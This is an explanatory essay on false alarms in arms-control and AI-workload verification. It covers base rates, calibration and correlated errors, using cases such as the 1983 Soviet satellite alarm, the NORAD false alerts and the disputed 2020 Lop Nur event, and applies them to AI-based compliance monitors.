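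Other information would help much more, such as the size of each workload and whether the operator declared it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that the workloads of concern are very large, so a cloud provider can ignore most of what its customers run. If a size filter left 500 workloads, including all 10 violations and no permitted training, the classifier would raise about 15 false alarms, and 40% of its alarms would be true.

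Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that learns the electrical pattern of an operator's declared work and flags anything that looks different. An alarm indicates undeclared work, but not whether that work is training. When the chip ran undeclared jobs unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. A higher score did not make training more likely, because training and non-AI work scored in the same narrow range. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which calls for an inquiry.

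### Repeated tests and unfamiliar work

Continuous monitoring multiplies false alarms, as monthly testing does at a plutonium plant. If the classifier checked each workload once an hour and its errors were independent, a compliant workload would have a 53% chance of at least one false alarm a day. If a single alarm were enough for suspicion, more than 5,000 of the 9,990 compliant workloads would be suspected on an average day, along with the 10 violations.

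Designers can require several positive results before the system raises an alarm. Kimpson's monitor examines five seconds of electrical current at a time and raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive readings are positive. If errors were independent, that rule would reduce a false-alarm probability of 3.06% to 0.03%. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because a job that resembles training at one moment usually still resembles it a few seconds later.

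With this rule, Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. If each of the 4,000 chips in the archive's data center had its own monitor with the same rate, staff would receive nearly 11,000 false alarms a day. The true figure could be far higher or lower, since one alarm is very little evidence for a rate. The chip was also idle for most of those hours. It ran a model for less than half an hour, and although there were no alarms in that time, the test was too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour.

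The probability of a false alarm also depends on how closely the monitored work resembles the work used to test the monitor. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 97% accuracy for a classifier that uses power draw, but all the data came from a single chip, and the paper does not establish that the result carries over to other hardware. Kimpson applied two published versions of this classifier to new recordings, including some of a permitted task in which a model reads users' prompts before answering. One version mislabeled every sample of this task as training, while the other mislabeled only 2.4% of them. An inspector could not have predicted from either version which result it would give.

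The same work on the same chip can look different on another day. When Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of permitted work, a check against it flagged 11% of the rest of that session and 29% of the same kind of work on other days. At a false-alarm probability of 29%, the example with 10,000 workloads would produce about 2,900 false alarms and a predictive value of 0.3%. Recording the reference over several days reduces the problem, but somebody has to keep it up to date. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that workload classifiers would have to account for changes in hardware, software packages and algorithms. A popular software update could therefore set off false alarms at many compliant data centers in the same week.

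### Stated confidence and calibration

Many classifiers output a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and a language model that reviews a case can output a confidence level, such as 99%. These numbers are *calibrated* if they match the actual frequencies, so that 99% of the cases rated at 99% are violations. A model can rank cases well from least to most suspicious and still be badly calibrated, for example if only 60% of the cases it rates at 99% are violations.

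Checking calibration requires cases with known outcomes. If a model gives 99% confidence in each of 100 cases, it should be wrong about once if it is calibrated, and about five times if it is really right 95% of the time. Telling these apart reliably takes hundreds of cases. Treaty bodies do not have that many, and the IAEA had only six cases of non-compliance up to 2022. Designers of an AI enforcer would have to rely on staged violations, which may not resemble real ones.

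Calibration on staged cases also does not carry over when the base rate changes. Suppose half of the test cases are violations and the model is perfectly calibrated on them. A rating of 99% then means that the evidence multiplies the odds of a violation by 99. If one real workload in 1,000 is a violation, the same evidence yields a probability of only 9%. An enforcer that acts at 99% confidence would be wrong ten times out of eleven, unless its designers had corrected for the difference in base rates.

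### When nobody knows the base rate

No one knows the base rate of violations of an AI agreement that does not exist yet, and even for existing treaties, successful violations leave no record. A more basic objection is that the base rate is not fixed. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent like the weather. Carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of rain, but drivers speed less when they expect police, and police patrol less when few people speed. In Tsebelis's model, a higher fine reduces patrols and leaves the amount of speeding unchanged.

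Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debated that model in *Crime and Punishment*, where Bianco argued that it should cover repeated encounters instead of a single one. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) likewise makes the assumption, standard in arms control theory, that a state decides strategically whether to violate, so its decision may depend on how good the monitoring is.

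O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, applied Bayes' rule to a case where the probability of cheating depends on the accuracy of the test. One state decides whether to cheat, and another sees an imperfect signal of guilt or innocence and decides whether to accuse. In his example, a better test raises the detection probability from 30% to 76% and lowers the false-alarm probability from 20% to 10%. Because the inspected state knows this, its probability of cheating falls from 53% to 12%. The chance that a "guilty" signal is correct also falls, from 63% to 50%, although the observing government is better off overall.

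Deterrence makes the problem of false alarms worse. An agreement that works well has few violations, so most of its alarms will be false. Designers also cannot measure the base rate of violations once and build it into an enforcer, because states will adjust to how the enforcer behaves.

They can still calculate the predictive value for a range of base rates. The table shows these values for the workload classifier's error rates, again assuming that all training is forbidden.

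| Base rate | Predictive value of one alarm | After two fully independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 51% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 9% |

A single alarm is more likely true than false only if more than about 3% of monitored workloads are violations. Judging whether that is plausible doesn't require knowing the exact base rate. The National Research Council argues similarly that, although the true number of spies is unknown, their base rate would be very low even if there were ten times as many as the press has reported.

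For AI workloads, a base rate of 3% seems far too high in routine monitoring. Even a cheating state might hide only one forbidden run among 100,000 permitted jobs. The classifier would raise about 3,060 false alarms whether or not the state cheated, so one more alarm would be almost no evidence of cheating. The base rate could be much higher if inspectors looked only at very large jobs, or at one building that an informant had named.

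Governments that agree on all the technical facts can also disagree about an alarm if they assume different base rates. O'Neill points out that two observers with different prior beliefs can rationally reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. If one government believes that a tenth of its rival's large workloads are forbidden, it should consider an alarm 78% likely to be true. An ally that puts the share at one in 1,000 should consider the same alarm only 3% likely to be true.

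## Corroboration and shared errors in missile warning

In the earlier example, a second alarm raised the chance of a real violation from 3% to 51%. That calculation assumed that the two monitors' errors were independent. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades trying to meet this condition in missile warning, where a false alarm could have started a nuclear war.

### What a second check adds

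*Corroboration* here means confirming an alarm with a sensor that detects a different physical effect. American satellites detect infrared radiation from a missile's hot exhaust, and ground radars later detect radio waves reflected from the missile. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a US Senate inquiry, call this arrangement "dual phenomenology". It helps because the two kinds of sensor are vulnerable to different sources of error. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, but an infrared satellite would have detected no exhaust.

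Two checks that use different sensors are not independent if their data pass through the same computer. A *common-cause error* is a single fault or blind spot that makes several apparently separate checks wrong together.

Even a rare common-cause error matters a great deal. Suppose each check has a 1% false-alarm probability, and in one of every 1,000 cases a shared fault sets off all the checks together. The fault causes only a tenth of each check's false alarms, so testing the checks one at a time would not reveal it.

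| Number of checks that must agree | False-alarm probability if errors are independent | False-alarm probability with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |

With the shared fault, two checks raise a joint false alarm about 11 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Adding a third check barely lowers that rate. If one case in 1,000 is a violation and the checks never miss one, a double alarm is correct 91% of the time with independent errors but only 48% with the shared fault.

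### Sunlight over Montana

The Soviet Union's Oko ("Eye") satellites went on combat duty in 1982. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that each satellite followed a long, narrow orbit from which it could watch the American missile fields for about six hours a day. Its sensors could not pick out a missile against the Earth's surface, so it viewed the fields at a grazing angle, where a rising missile would appear against the blackness of space. At that angle the atmosphere also absorbed much of the sunlight reflected from below.

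Shortly after midnight, Moscow time, on September 26, 1983, the satellite Cosmos-1382 was near the top of its orbit above northern Europe. It was still daylight in Montana, where Malmstrom Air Force Base had a large missile field. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed the geometry in *False alarm, nuclear danger* and found that the satellite, Malmstrom and the sun were in a straight line when the alarm sounded.

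They suggest that high clouds above the base reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. Clouds normally scatter light in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. High clouds also had less air above them to absorb the light. They call this explanation a guess, and it is uncertain whether the clouds were there. Podvig's later history attributes the false alarm to software that could not handle reflections from the sun, which is compatible with this explanation.

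The system at the control center south of Moscow reported one launch, then another, and eventually five. If the reconstruction is right, sunlight reflected off different clouds in turn, so the later reports had the same cause as the first and added almost no evidence to it.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command, had to judge whether the warning was real. According to a case study by Chatham House, a London research institute, he checked readings from other Oko satellites and they matched. If so, the match was weak corroboration because the satellites shared a design. The console also gave the warning its highest reliability rating. This reportedly made Petrov more suspicious, because he did not think the system could justify that rating under those conditions.

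Soviet radars would have shown nothing when Petrov made up his mind, even if the attack had been real. He decided in less than five minutes, according to a note printed with Forden, Podvig and Postol's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001). A missile from Montana would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and the radars could see warheads only once they had risen above the horizon, about 15 minutes before impact. Waiting for the radars would have used up the extra 15 minutes that the satellites were supposed to provide. Retellings often add that the radars showed nothing, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) mentions this alongside Petrov's doubts about the satellites.

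Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm, mainly because he expected an American first strike to be massive and five missiles were too few. He also knew that the satellite system had flaws, and he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. His main reason was an assumption about American strategy, which would have been wrong if the United States had launched a small strike. His doubts about the equipment were better founded, given the satellites' record of malfunctions.

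### What would have happened without Petrov

Much of this story comes from interviews that Petrov gave years later. The Soviet authorities kept the incident secret, and it became public only in the 1990s, when the retired general Yuri Votintsev mentioned it in his memoirs. Specialists also disagree about how many Oko satellites were in orbit. Forden and colleagues say there were nine at the time, while Podvig later counted seven in 1982 and nine only in 1987.

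Accounts also differ on whether the alarm went to the Soviet General Staff automatically. The note printed with the 2001 article states that it did. Forden and colleagues consider it possible, because Petrov recalled the General Staff calling him for more information. If the alarm was forwarded automatically, senior officers would have seen it before Petrov had assessed it.

A warning from Petrov would not have triggered an automatic launch, although popular accounts sometimes suggest it would. According to Chatham House, Petrov reported to the warning system's headquarters, which reported to the General Staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Chatham House also believes that Soviet policy was to launch once an attack was under way, not on a warning alone. Podvig concludes that early warning had a rather limited role in Soviet nuclear operations, partly because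 the system was designed to detect large attacks and could not reliably detect single missiles.

The Soviet Union developed a semi-automatic launch system, Perimeter, during the 1980s. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes Perimeter's conditions for a launch, which included nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. A satellite alarm alone would not have met those conditions, and even if they had been met, a few officers in a bunker would still have had to act.

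No one knows how the General Staff and Andropov would have responded if Petrov had confirmed the report of five missiles, so the phrase "averted nuclear war", used in Physics Today, goes beyond the evidence. His confirmation would still have removed one safeguard at a dangerous time. Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that they believed was an American spy plane, killing all 269 people on board.

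In 1984 the Soviet Union placed an Oko satellite in geostationary orbit. It watched the missile fields from a different direction than the other Oko satellites, so a cloud that reflected sunlight toward them would not also reflect it toward the new one. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. The second viewpoint removed this shared source of error, but the new satellite had the same type of sensor as the others, so only the radars could corroborate a warning by a different physical method.

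### Test data in the live system

Four command posts shared the American warning data in 1979: the headquarters of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, in Colorado; Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's backup site.

On November 9, 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack entered NORAD's live warning system. The simulated attack appeared on screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. The displays agreed because they all showed the output of the same computer system. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president could direct a nuclear war, without the president on board.

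Sensors that did not depend on the faulty data exposed the error. NORAD staff contacted radar sites, which had detected no missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that after six minutes without satellite confirmation, officials decided there was no attack.

Many accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists', blame a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion, because software used to test the computers had somehow transferred the simulated attack to the regular display. NORAD's commander reported in a letter to the Air Force's chief of staff that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault (Hartinger, 1980). He left open whether a person, a computer or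 both had caused it.

The most dramatic part of the story is also doubtful. In a memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates repeated what Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, had told him. Brzezinski said that a military aide, William Odom, woke him to report that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and that he was a minute from calling Carter when Odom told him it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) shows that Odom did receive a call at four in the morning, but on October 3 and about a single missile supposedly launched from a submarine off Oregon. Gates's version may combine the two events.

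### A faulty chip

The 1980 alarms are better documented. NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to confirm that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the equipment that prepared them began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

On June 3, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes, its bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first warning, the screens showed 2,020 missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already hit their targets. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, gives this sequence and a duration of about half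 an hour.

The officers had several reasons to doubt the screens. Satellites and radars showed no launches, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. NORAD's own display showed nothing, because its data bypassed the faulty equipment. The disagreement between the displays was useful evidence of an error, which would have been harder to recognize if the chip had sent the same false number to everyone.

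The response continued even after the officers had recognized the mistake. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Calling the conference triggered a standard precaution in which the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

Three days later NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and false warnings appeared again. The bomber crews started their engines a second time because a software change meant to catch the error had failed. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It later changed the format of its test messages and installed a display showing what it was sending to others. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers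 at any sign of attack. The command told him that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors.

These measures removed known faults, but others remained. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found in 1985 that NORAD's false warnings had continued.

### The Norwegian rocket

*False alarm, nuclear danger* recounts how Russian radars detected a rocket rising from an island off northwest Norway on January 25, 1995. The radars were working, but their limited resolution made it hard to identify the rocket, which was carrying scientific instruments. In the usual account, Norway had announced the launch in advance but the notice did not reach the radar crews, and the alert went as far as President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. The rocket's path then showed that it was not heading for Russia.

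Corroboration could have helped only partly. Podvig's reconstruction shows that first-generation satellites were monitoring the American missile fields that morning and could have detected a mass launch from there. They were not designed to detect missiles fired from submarines, so a lack of satellite warnings could not rule out a single missile from the Norwegian Sea. The launch notice was the most useful second source for assessing that possibility.

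### What near misses can show

The famous incidents were a tiny share of the alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences American officers held to evaluate warning data, from routine checks to the final stage, which would have included the president.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
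| Threat assessment, with senior commanders | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 | 0 |

Every routine conference followed a real physical signal or a change in the sensors. The four threat assessments concerned a rocket body falling from orbit, the 1979 test data, a Soviet training launch and the faulty chip. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth, on June 6, 1980, but Brown's memorandum records only a display conference that day.

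Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the data to be false. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought the outcome could have been worse if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Both positions can be right, because the safeguards worked on those days but were not tested in a crisis.

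The record is also too small to show that escalation was very unlikely. Even if each of the four threat assessments had had a 50% chance of leading to a missile attack conference, there would have been a one in 16 chance that none did. The record is incomplete as well, because before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false data caused by its computers or communications equipment, which its spokesmen thought occurred two or three times a year. The public learned only decades later of a six-second false warning on May 28, 1980, caused by the same faulty equipment.

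Estimating the risk therefore requires a model, and the result depends more on the model's assumptions than on the alarm counts. The 147 possible-threat conferences in 18 months amount to about 98 a year. If the alarms occur at random, half come from satellites and half from radars, and each takes ten minutes to resolve, a false satellite alarm and a false radar alarm would overlap about once every 11 years, even without a common cause. Few such pairs would look like the same attack, which lowers the risk, but alarms that come in bursts would overlap more often. Estimating the probability of war also requires an assumption about how likely leaders are to believe the warning and launch, which cannot be derived from a count of near misses.

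### AI monitors with the same blind spots

An AI enforcer could have many monitors and still depend on one source of data. Suppose three companies' models independently review the archive's data center using the same six days of power readings, and all three classify the flat load as training. Their agreement resembles that of the three command posts in November 1979. Adding temperature readings would help little, because heavy load raises both a chip's power draw and its temperature.

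The models may also make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data or were built from the same base model. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Errors were more similar between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies, so better models will not necessarily be more independent.

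Later studies also found that models tend to share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the others often outvoted it.

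Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the case closest to a false finding, in which two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both accept one is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors because the models' individual error rates were high.

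Correlation would matter far more for accurate monitors. If two monitors each have a 1% false-alarm probability and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, both raise a false alarm in 0.27% of compliant cases, 27 times the rate for independent errors. The 0.26 figure comes from tests on written claims and may not hold for power readings or job records. In Kimpson's test, two versions of one power classifier gave opposite results on the same permitted task, which shows that even closely related monitors can err differently.

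Designers can measure the joint false alarm rate by running the monitors together on permitted work. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 varied workloads with no joint false alarms. That is a large number, but permitted work is plentiful, unlike real violations.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that does not require knowing the right answers. They give two models a claim and its opposite. For an AI agreement, these might be "this job exceeded the limit" and "this job did not exceed the limit." If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The test cannot detect a consistent mistake, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, as they might if both had misread the archive's power load in the same way.

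For the archive, a meter on the network cables would provide better corroboration than another model, because training produces much heavier traffic between chips. The readings would have to reach the inspectors independently of the software handling the power data, just as Strategic Air Command's officers needed data directly from the sensors to check what NORAD was sending them.

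## Real signals given the wrong explanation

A second, independent sensor can confirm that something happened without showing what it was or who caused it. A wrong accusation can therefore come from any of three mistakes. A *false event* never happened, such as an explosion that software pieces together from unrelated tremors. A *misidentification* gives a real event the wrong cause, as when an analyst mistakes an earthquake for a nuclear test. An *attribution error* blames the wrong party for an event whose cause is known. The case of the archive's data center was a misidentification, because the meters correctly recorded a heavy load. If a foreign customer had rented the chips under a false name and trained a forbidden model, accusing the host government of ordering the training would have been an attribution error.

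Better sensors help most against false events. A real earthquake should register at every sensitive station within range, so each added station is another chance to notice that no signal arrived. Better sensors help less with misidentification, because they also detect more small events that need explaining. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a network that lowers its detection threshold from magnitude 4 to magnitude 3 has about ten times as many to identify, and the new ones are the faintest. Better seismometers cannot settle attribution, because they do not record which government ordered an explosion.

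### From automatic lists to a reviewed bulletin

False events are common in the CTBTO's network before people intervene. At each station, software compares the average strength of the ground motion over a short window with the average over a long one, and flags a signal when the ratio passes a threshold (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*). Other software then searches for a place and time that would account for signals at several stations. The system produces three automatic lists of events. According to the CTBTO, the second list adds data that the system requests from auxiliary stations, and the third is ready within six hours.

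Analysts rejected more than 58% of the events that the software found in the data studied in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026). The software's main weakness is that it considers only the stations that detected something. It can combine distant, unrelated signals into one event that fits all of them quite well, even though a station much closer to the supposed source recorded nothing. Analysts treat the lack of a detection at the closer station as strong evidence that the event is false.

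The software also misses real events. According to Kitov, about 60% of the events in the reviewed bulletin began on the third automatic list, and analysts found the rest in other ways. Other counts suggest that analysts add closer to 20% by hand. Ali and Alamneh count 815,005 events in the reviewed bulletins from 2000 to 2024, or about 89 a day. If Kitov's 60% and the 58% rejection rate both held throughout that period, analysts would have rejected about 70 false events a day.

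Newer methods reduce both kinds of error. NET-VISA, a program based on Bayes' rule, accounts for the probability that a station will report a signal that isn't there or miss one that is. It missed 60% fewer events than the older software, according to *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017). Cohen and colleagues instead score how well each proposed event fits the physics, including at stations that detected nothing, and feed a few of these scores into a simple classifier. They chose a simple one so that analysts could see why it rejected an event, since governments may rely on the result to judge compliance.

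Kitov uses a third method, which searches for signals shaped like those of a known earlier event nearby. In past trials, it added 50 to 70% more events to the reviewed bulletin. However, it cannot find an event in a place with no recorded earlier events, and a state violating a test ban might prefer to test there.

These methods all address whether an event took place. A separate automatic screen assesses the cause, but for most events it gives no answer. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham give the expected long-run share of events for each screening result. The last column applies those shares to the average of 32,600 reviewed events a year.

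| Result of screening | Share | Events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Screened out as natural or otherwise non-nuclear | 32% | 10,400 |
| Not considered, because the magnitude is below 3.5 | 35% | 11,400 |
| Not enough data | 19% | 6,200 |
| Considered, but not screened out | 14% | 4,600 |

Analysts have located the 4,600 events in the last row and confirmed that they are real. Almost certainly, nearly all of them are earthquakes or industrial blasts. A system that treated every event that failed the screen as suspicious would still produce about a dozen accusations a day.

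The treaty leaves the final judgment to member states partly because governments have evidence the network lacks, such as satellite photographs and intercepted messages. It also does so because the network depends on stations in the territory of the states it monitors, and a technical office that accused those states might lose their cooperation. The arrangement keeps the data credible to rival governments, but it also lets a state with good intelligence services make an accusation that nobody else can check.

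### The Kara Sea, August 1997

Location is usually the first clue to an event's cause, but small events are often hard to locate precisely. In June 1995 a magnitude 3.4 tremor occurred near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. The islands have few earthquakes, so any tremor there attracts attention. The best estimate of its location was about 100 km offshore, but NORSAR's *The seismic event on Novaya Zemlya 13 June 1995* (1996) noted that the margin of error was too large to exclude a source on land.

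Two years later, on August 16, 1997, seismic stations in northern Europe and Russia recorded a similar tremor, of about magnitude 3.5. American intelligence had been watching activity at the test site that looked like preparations for a nuclear test. On August 28 the *Washington Times* reported that officials suspected Russia of carrying one out. The Pentagon confirmed a seismic event with "explosive characteristics" near the site, and the United States asked Russia for an explanation. Russia replied that the event was an earthquake at sea. President Clinton was about to send the test-ban treaty to the Senate, and its opponents could now cite a suspected violation.

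Seismologists outside the government reached a different conclusion, mostly from open data. The event had occurred beneath the Kara Sea, about 130 km southeast of the test site, and the margin of error did not extend to the site. The shape of the signal also pointed to an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions and mainly produces compressional waves, while an earthquake slides rock along a fault and produces strong shear waves. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia University compared a northern Finnish station's recording of the event with its recording of a 1990 Soviet nuclear test on Novaya Zemlya. The shear waves were much stronger, relative to the compressional waves, in the 1997 recording. Norwegian analysts also found a smaller tremor from about the same place some four hours later, consistent with an aftershock. This is the weakest of the three arguments,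 because the ground can also shift after an explosion.

On November 4 the CIA announced that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unconnected with the activity at the test site. A panel of outside experts it had consulted thought the seismic data alone could not establish with certainty whether the event was an earthquake or some kind of explosion. Most seismologists who have studied it since consider it an earthquake.

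The suspicion came largely from a coincidence between two accurate observations, activity at a test site and a tremor in the same region. The instruments had worked, though more sensitive ones might have resolved the question sooner. An automated system that combined the two observations as independent evidence of a test would have made the same mistake more quickly.

### The Vela flash of 1979

Experts still disagree about a signal that an American satellite recorded on September 22, 1979. The satellite belonged to the Vela series, which the United States had built to detect nuclear explosions. Its two light sensors recorded a double flash while it was monitoring the ocean between southern Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a very short flash, dims while the shock wave hides the fireball, and then brightens again for longer. Vela satellites had recorded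 41 earlier double flashes, all from nuclear tests.

A White House panel under Jack Ruina, an engineer at MIT, concluded in 1980 that this signal probably did not come from a nuclear explosion. The satellite's two sensors gave readings of the flashes' relative brightness that differed in a way they had not for known tests, which suggested a source close to the satellite. The panel proposed that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors. Aircraft sent to collect radioactive debris found none.

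Several American intelligence agencies and weapons scientists thought the panel was wrong. The Naval Research Laboratory had found underwater sounds consistent with an explosion near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep slaughtered weeks after the flash was also evidence of a test. Together, the light, sound and iodine make a test more likely than not, but each has an alternative explanation and no government has admitted to a test.

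Even if better light sensors on the satellite had confirmed an explosion, they could not have shown who was responsible. American officials first suspected South Africa, which had a secret weapons program and was close to the suspected location. Records it opened in the 1990s suggest that it had not finished its first nuclear device by September 1979, and most of those who now believe there was a test attribute it to Israel, perhaps with South African help. Sanctions on South Africa alone, based on its proximity, might have punished a country that played a minor part or none.

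### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

The current dispute concerns a much weaker signal. In a Geneva speech on February 6, 2026, *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, DiNanno (2026) accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests, including one on June 22, 2020. He said that China had also been preparing for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons" of TNT, and had used *decoupling* to hide its activities, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shaking. DiNanno gave no yield for the 2020 test, but Zhou (2026), in *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations*, a report in the state newspaper China Daily, applied the "hundreds of tons" figure to tests already conducted, including that one.

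*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. In 2019 Washington had expressed only "concerns". China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

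On the day of the accusation, the CTBTO (2026) reported that its network had detected nothing on June 22, 2020 that was consistent with a nuclear weapon test. Eleven days after that report, the CTBTO (2026) disclosed that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question. Both were far below the 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify a test, and the data alone could not establish their cause.

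The public US case for an explosion rests on a recording from one station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, put the event's magnitude at 2.75 and saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismology foundation, agreed that the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, as they would be for an explosion. But earthquakes send out shear waves unevenly, so one station may lie in a direction where they are weak. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

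A magnitude 4.8 tremor near the same site in February 2022 was easier to interpret. It was two magnitude units larger than the 2020 event, so the ground motion was roughly 100 times stronger. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, found that the tremor's signals at several distances resembled those of earlier local earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests.

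*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), published by the German foreign-policy institute SWP, makes the most detailed public argument that China probably did test. It says the State Department estimated a yield of 10 tons from the seismic signal. Decoupling in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a decoupled explosion would have had an actual yield of 200 to 400 tons, too large for the chemical explosives used in permitted weapons experiments. The paper attributes the second signal to the collapse of the cavity.

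This reasoning is partly circular. The larger yield follows only if the explosion was decoupled, and the main reason to assume decoupling is the belief that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without that assumption, the estimate is 10 tons, which is within the range of an ordinary industrial blast. The collapse theory also has a problem, because the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 59 km apart. If exact, they would rule out a shared cavity, but locations for such faint events may be wrong by tens of kilometers. SWP itself calls the evidence inconclusive.

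Kitov's study shows that there are many other candidates. He searched three days of network data around June 22 for weak events in a roughly 780 by 750 km area of western China. His software found 30, of which the reviewed bulletin contained only one. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which suggests mining and other industry. The disputed signals, at 09:18, fall within those hours. Analysts have not reviewed the software's detections, so some may be false. But at ten a day, the area would produce 3,650 events a year. If one in 20 looked like an explosion at a single station, there would be about 180 suspicious events a year, though few of them would be near the test site.

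The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how the United States picked the signal. An explosion-like tremor near Lop Nur would be strong corroboration if an informant or an intercepted message had already pointed to June 22, but weak evidence if analysts found it by searching years of recordings for something suspicious. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had any intelligence beyond the seismic data.

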